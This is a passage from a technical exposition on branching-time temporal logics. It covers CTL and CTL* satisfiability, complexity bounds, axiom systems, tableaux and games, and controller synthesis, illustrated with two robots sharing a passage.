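2. Draw an arrow from one set to another unless an AX formula or a negated EX formula in the first set forbids it.
3. Delete every set that contains an unfulfillable promise, such as EX p without an arrow to a set containing p. Repeat until nothing changes.

The formula is satisfiable exactly when some remaining set contains it. Any set that contains both engineers' requirements and in1 also contains EX in1 and AX ¬in1. EX in1 requires an arrow to a set with in1, and AX ¬in1 rules one out, so the algorithm deletes the set. A set with both requirements but without in1 also contains EX in1, so it too requires an arrow to a set with in1. Because of AG, that next set must also contain both requirements, which means the algorithm has already deleted it. The algorithm therefore deletes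 the set without in1 as well. No set with both requirements remains, so they cannot be met together.

The running time is exponential in the length of the formula. No algorithm can do fundamentally better, because satisfiability for CTL is EXPTIME-complete.

### Why CTL* takes another exponential

CTL* satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete. *The Complexity of Tree Automata and Logics of Programs* (Emerson and Jutla, 1999) proves the upper bound. A satisfiable CTL* formula of length k is true at the root of some infinite tree in which each state has at most k next states. A program can therefore build an automaton that accepts essentially those trees that satisfy the formula, then test whether it accepts any tree.

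As in ATL* checking, the automaton has to be deterministic along each path. The reason here is that two paths can have the same beginning, and a guess that suits one may be wrong for the other. Making the automaton deterministic in this way makes its size doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Emerson and Jutla describe the acceptance condition as pairs of coloured lights. A path is acceptable if, for at least one pair, the red light flashes finitely often and the green light infinitely often. Their algorithm tests an automaton with m states and n pairs in time (mn)^O(n), which is exponential only in n. For a CTL* formula of length k, leaving out constants, m is 2^(2^k) and n is 2^k, so mⁿ is 2^(2^(2k)), which is still doubly exponential. The best earlier method took triply exponential time on a deterministic computer.

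The lower bound is older and comes from Vardi and Stockmeyer (1985), in *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds for Modal Logics of Programs*. They wrote CTL* formulas that describe the computation of an alternating machine, an abstract computer that can require either one or all of its possible next moves to lead to success. Given an exponential amount of memory, such machines solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME. Johannsen and Lange, in *CTL+ is Complete for Double Exponential Time*, explain how the encoding works:

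- A stretch of a path represents the machine's memory at one moment, with one state for each memory cell.
- A few basic facts serve as the binary digits of a cell's number, so a short formula can refer to exponentially many cells.
- Each state also has a copy of itself on a side branch. A path that turns off there marks one particular cell, so a path formula can compare a cell with the same cell one moment later.
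- Where the machine has several possible moves, the tree branches.

The CTL* formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine accepts its input, and its length is polynomial in the size of the machine and input. A polynomial-time satisfiability checker for CTL* would therefore make every problem in 2EXPTIME solvable in polynomial time, which is impossible.

The greater expressive power of CTL* only partly explains why satisfiability is harder for CTL* than for CTL. CTL+ allows "and", "or" and "not" between path formulas after E or A, as in E(F in1 ∧ F in2), but no nesting of temporal operators. Every CTL+ formula has an equivalent in CTL. Johannsen and Lange nevertheless proved that satisfiability for CTL+ is 2EXPTIME-complete, because the CTL equivalent can be exponentially longer.

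These computational demands matter more here than in model checking, where an engineer can check requirements one at a time. A contradiction may involve any combination of requirements, so a satisfiability checker has to take the whole specification as one long formula.

### Proving formulas from axioms

Another way to show that a specification is contradictory is to derive its negation from axioms. Emerson and Halpern gave a complete axiom system for CTL in 1985. For CTL*, Mark Reynolds solved the problem much later, in *An axiomatization of full computation tree logic* (2001). *CTL\**, a thesis chapter from the university PUC-Rio, lists his sixteen axioms. They include the following:

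| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ψ₁ U ψ₂ ↔ ψ₂ ∨ (ψ₁ ∧ X(ψ₁ U ψ₂)) | "Until" is either fulfilled now or carried over to the next state. |
| G(ψ → Xψ) → (ψ → Gψ) | If ψ is true now and always passes on to the next state, it stays true. |
| Aψ → ψ | What is true on all paths is true on this one. |
| p → Ap | All paths from a state agree on its basic facts. |
| AXψ → XAψ | If ψ is true one step later on every path from here, it is true on every path from the next state. |

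The axiom AXψ → XAψ relies on fusion closure, since putting the present state in front of any path from the next state must again give a path of the model. The last axiom on the list expresses limit closure, the condition that a path exists if all its finite beginnings do:

```
AG(Eψ₁ → EX(Eψ₂ U Eψ₁)) → (Eψ₁ → EG(Eψ₂ U Eψ₁))
```

With in1 for ψ₁ and "true" for ψ₂, the axiom means that if robot 1 is inside now, and whenever it is inside it can be inside again later, then on some path it is inside infinitely often. Like Burgess's formula, this instance of the axiom fails if we admit only the paths on which robot 1 is inside finitely often, although those paths satisfy the axioms in the table.

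No axiom about single steps can replace this one, because every step of the missing path is allowed and only the infinite path is absent. An axiomatization of CTL must also ensure that such paths exist, but a simple rule is enough. If r implies that q is false and that some next state satisfies r, then r implies that on some path q is never true. The rule is sound because we can build this path one step at a time.

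In CTL*, the path may also have to satisfy a complicated path formula, and there may be no state formula that records how far the path has got. Latte and Lange (2012), in *Branching Time?*, trace the difficulty to the free nesting of path formulas, which in effect gives CTL* infinitely many temporal operators that a finite list of axioms has to cover. Reynolds's system also contains a rule called AA, which lets a proof introduce basic facts that do not occur in the formula to be proved. These facts can record, for instance, which robot went in last. Introducing them is safe because adding facts to the computation tree does not change the truth of a formula that does not mention them.

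The drawback is that a proof may need extra facts, and nothing in the formula limits which ones, so a program has no rule for when to stop searching. In 2012, Latte and Lange still considered the search for a simple axiom system open, and gave one for a large part of CTL*. *A Cyclic Proof System for Full Computation Tree Logic* (Afshari, Leigh and Menéndez Turata, 2023) gives a complete system that avoids the extra facts, because its rules only break a formula down into its parts, sometimes with an X in front. Proofs in this system are finite trees that may loop back to an earlier step. Each loop must meet a condition that rules out circular reasoning, which a program can check in time proportional to the size of the proof.

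### Tableaux and games

A tableau is a systematic attempt to build a model of a formula. The program splits the formula into what must be true now and what must be true next, and follows each alternative until it meets a contradiction or can loop back to an earlier state. Emerson and Halpern expected their tableau for CTL to do better in practice than listing all sets of subformulas, because it creates only the sets it needs, though the worst case is the same.

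*A Faster Tableau for CTL\** (Reynolds, 2013) presents a tableau for the full logic that compares favourably with game-based and automata-based methods. Like other tableaux, it is better at satisfiable formulas than at unsatisfiable ones, because it can stop once it finds a model but must rule out every alternative to show that none exists.

Latte and Lange turn the same construction into a game. One player tries to show that the formula is satisfiable, and chooses which alternative of an "or" to satisfy and whether to fulfil an "until" now or later. The opponent chooses which of the required next states to examine, and wins if a basic fact and its negation appear together or if the first player postpones an "until" forever. A winning strategy for the first player describes a tree model of the formula.

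With the two engineers' requirements, the opponent wins in two moves. AG EX in1 requires a next state with in1, and the opponent moves there. Robot 1 is now inside, so the first player has to accept AX ¬in1. The opponent then moves to the next state that EX in1 again requires, and that state has to contain both in1 and ¬in1.

### From a satisfiable formula to a program

Clarke and Emerson's 1982 paper on CTL covered synthesis as well as checking. Their goal was to derive a *synchronisation skeleton*, an outline of each process that shows only when it may pass from one phase to the next. The method tests whether the CTL specification is satisfiable. If it is, the test produces a finite model, from which the method extracts each process's part. For example, if the model were the passage with a lock, the arrow from s0 to s1 would become the instruction "robot 1 may go in if robot 2 is outside".

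This works because the method designs all the processes together and so controls how each one behaves. If robot 2 belongs to another company, knowing that AF in1 is satisfiable is of little use, since the model that satisfies it may depend on robot 2 staying away. Robot 1 then needs a strategy that works against every behaviour of robot 2. Finding one is the same problem as computing what a coalition can ensure, except that the result must be the strategy itself, not just a yes or no.

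Branching time matters in synthesis because a specification made only of A formulas lets the program remove options. A controller that parks robot 1 in the passage permanently satisfies "the robots are never inside together", but not AG EF in2. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2016), in *Quantified CTL with imperfect information*, study an extension of CTL* with quantifiers over basic facts, which can express such synthesis problems. A fact m₁ can mark the histories after which robot 1 moves, so "there is a controller for robot 1" becomes "there is a way of placing m₁". If robot 1 sees only part of the system, m₁ must have the same value after any two histories that look the same to robot 1.

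With two such robots, the formula has one quantifier for each controller. Model checking for this logic is undecidable if controllers can remember everything they have seen. Berthon and colleagues proved that it becomes decidable if the controller for each inner quantifier sees at least as much as the controllers for the quantifiers outside it. An engineer could then synthesise controllers for two robots if robot 2 sees everything robot 1 sees, but has no general method if each sees something the other does not. If controllers react only to the current state, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

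Recent work on several agents often uses linear time and probabilities instead. *Controller Synthesis Method for Multi-Agent System Based on Temporal Logic Specification* (Huang and Cao, 2025) divides the agents into a cooperating group and a group that competes with it. The competitors choose their actions with known probabilities. The task is to find a controller for the cooperating group that makes an LTL formula true with at least a given probability. The algorithm translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, lists all possible controllers and tests the resulting systems by probabilistic model checking.

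Suppose robot 1 is the cooperating group and robot 2 tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to move. Robot 1 has two actions in each of three states, so there are eight controllers. If the robots block each other and robot 1 always moves at s0, it gets in with probability 1. This result depends on robot 2 behaving at random, because robot 1 cannot guarantee getting in against a robot 2 that reacts to its choices.

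Listing all controllers soon becomes impractical, since forty states with two actions each give more than a trillion controllers. Huang and Cao's controllers also have no memory, so none of them lets both robots into the passage infinitely often, and memoryless strategies in ATL* have the same limitation. A controller that remembered which robot went in last would let both in infinitely often with probability 1.
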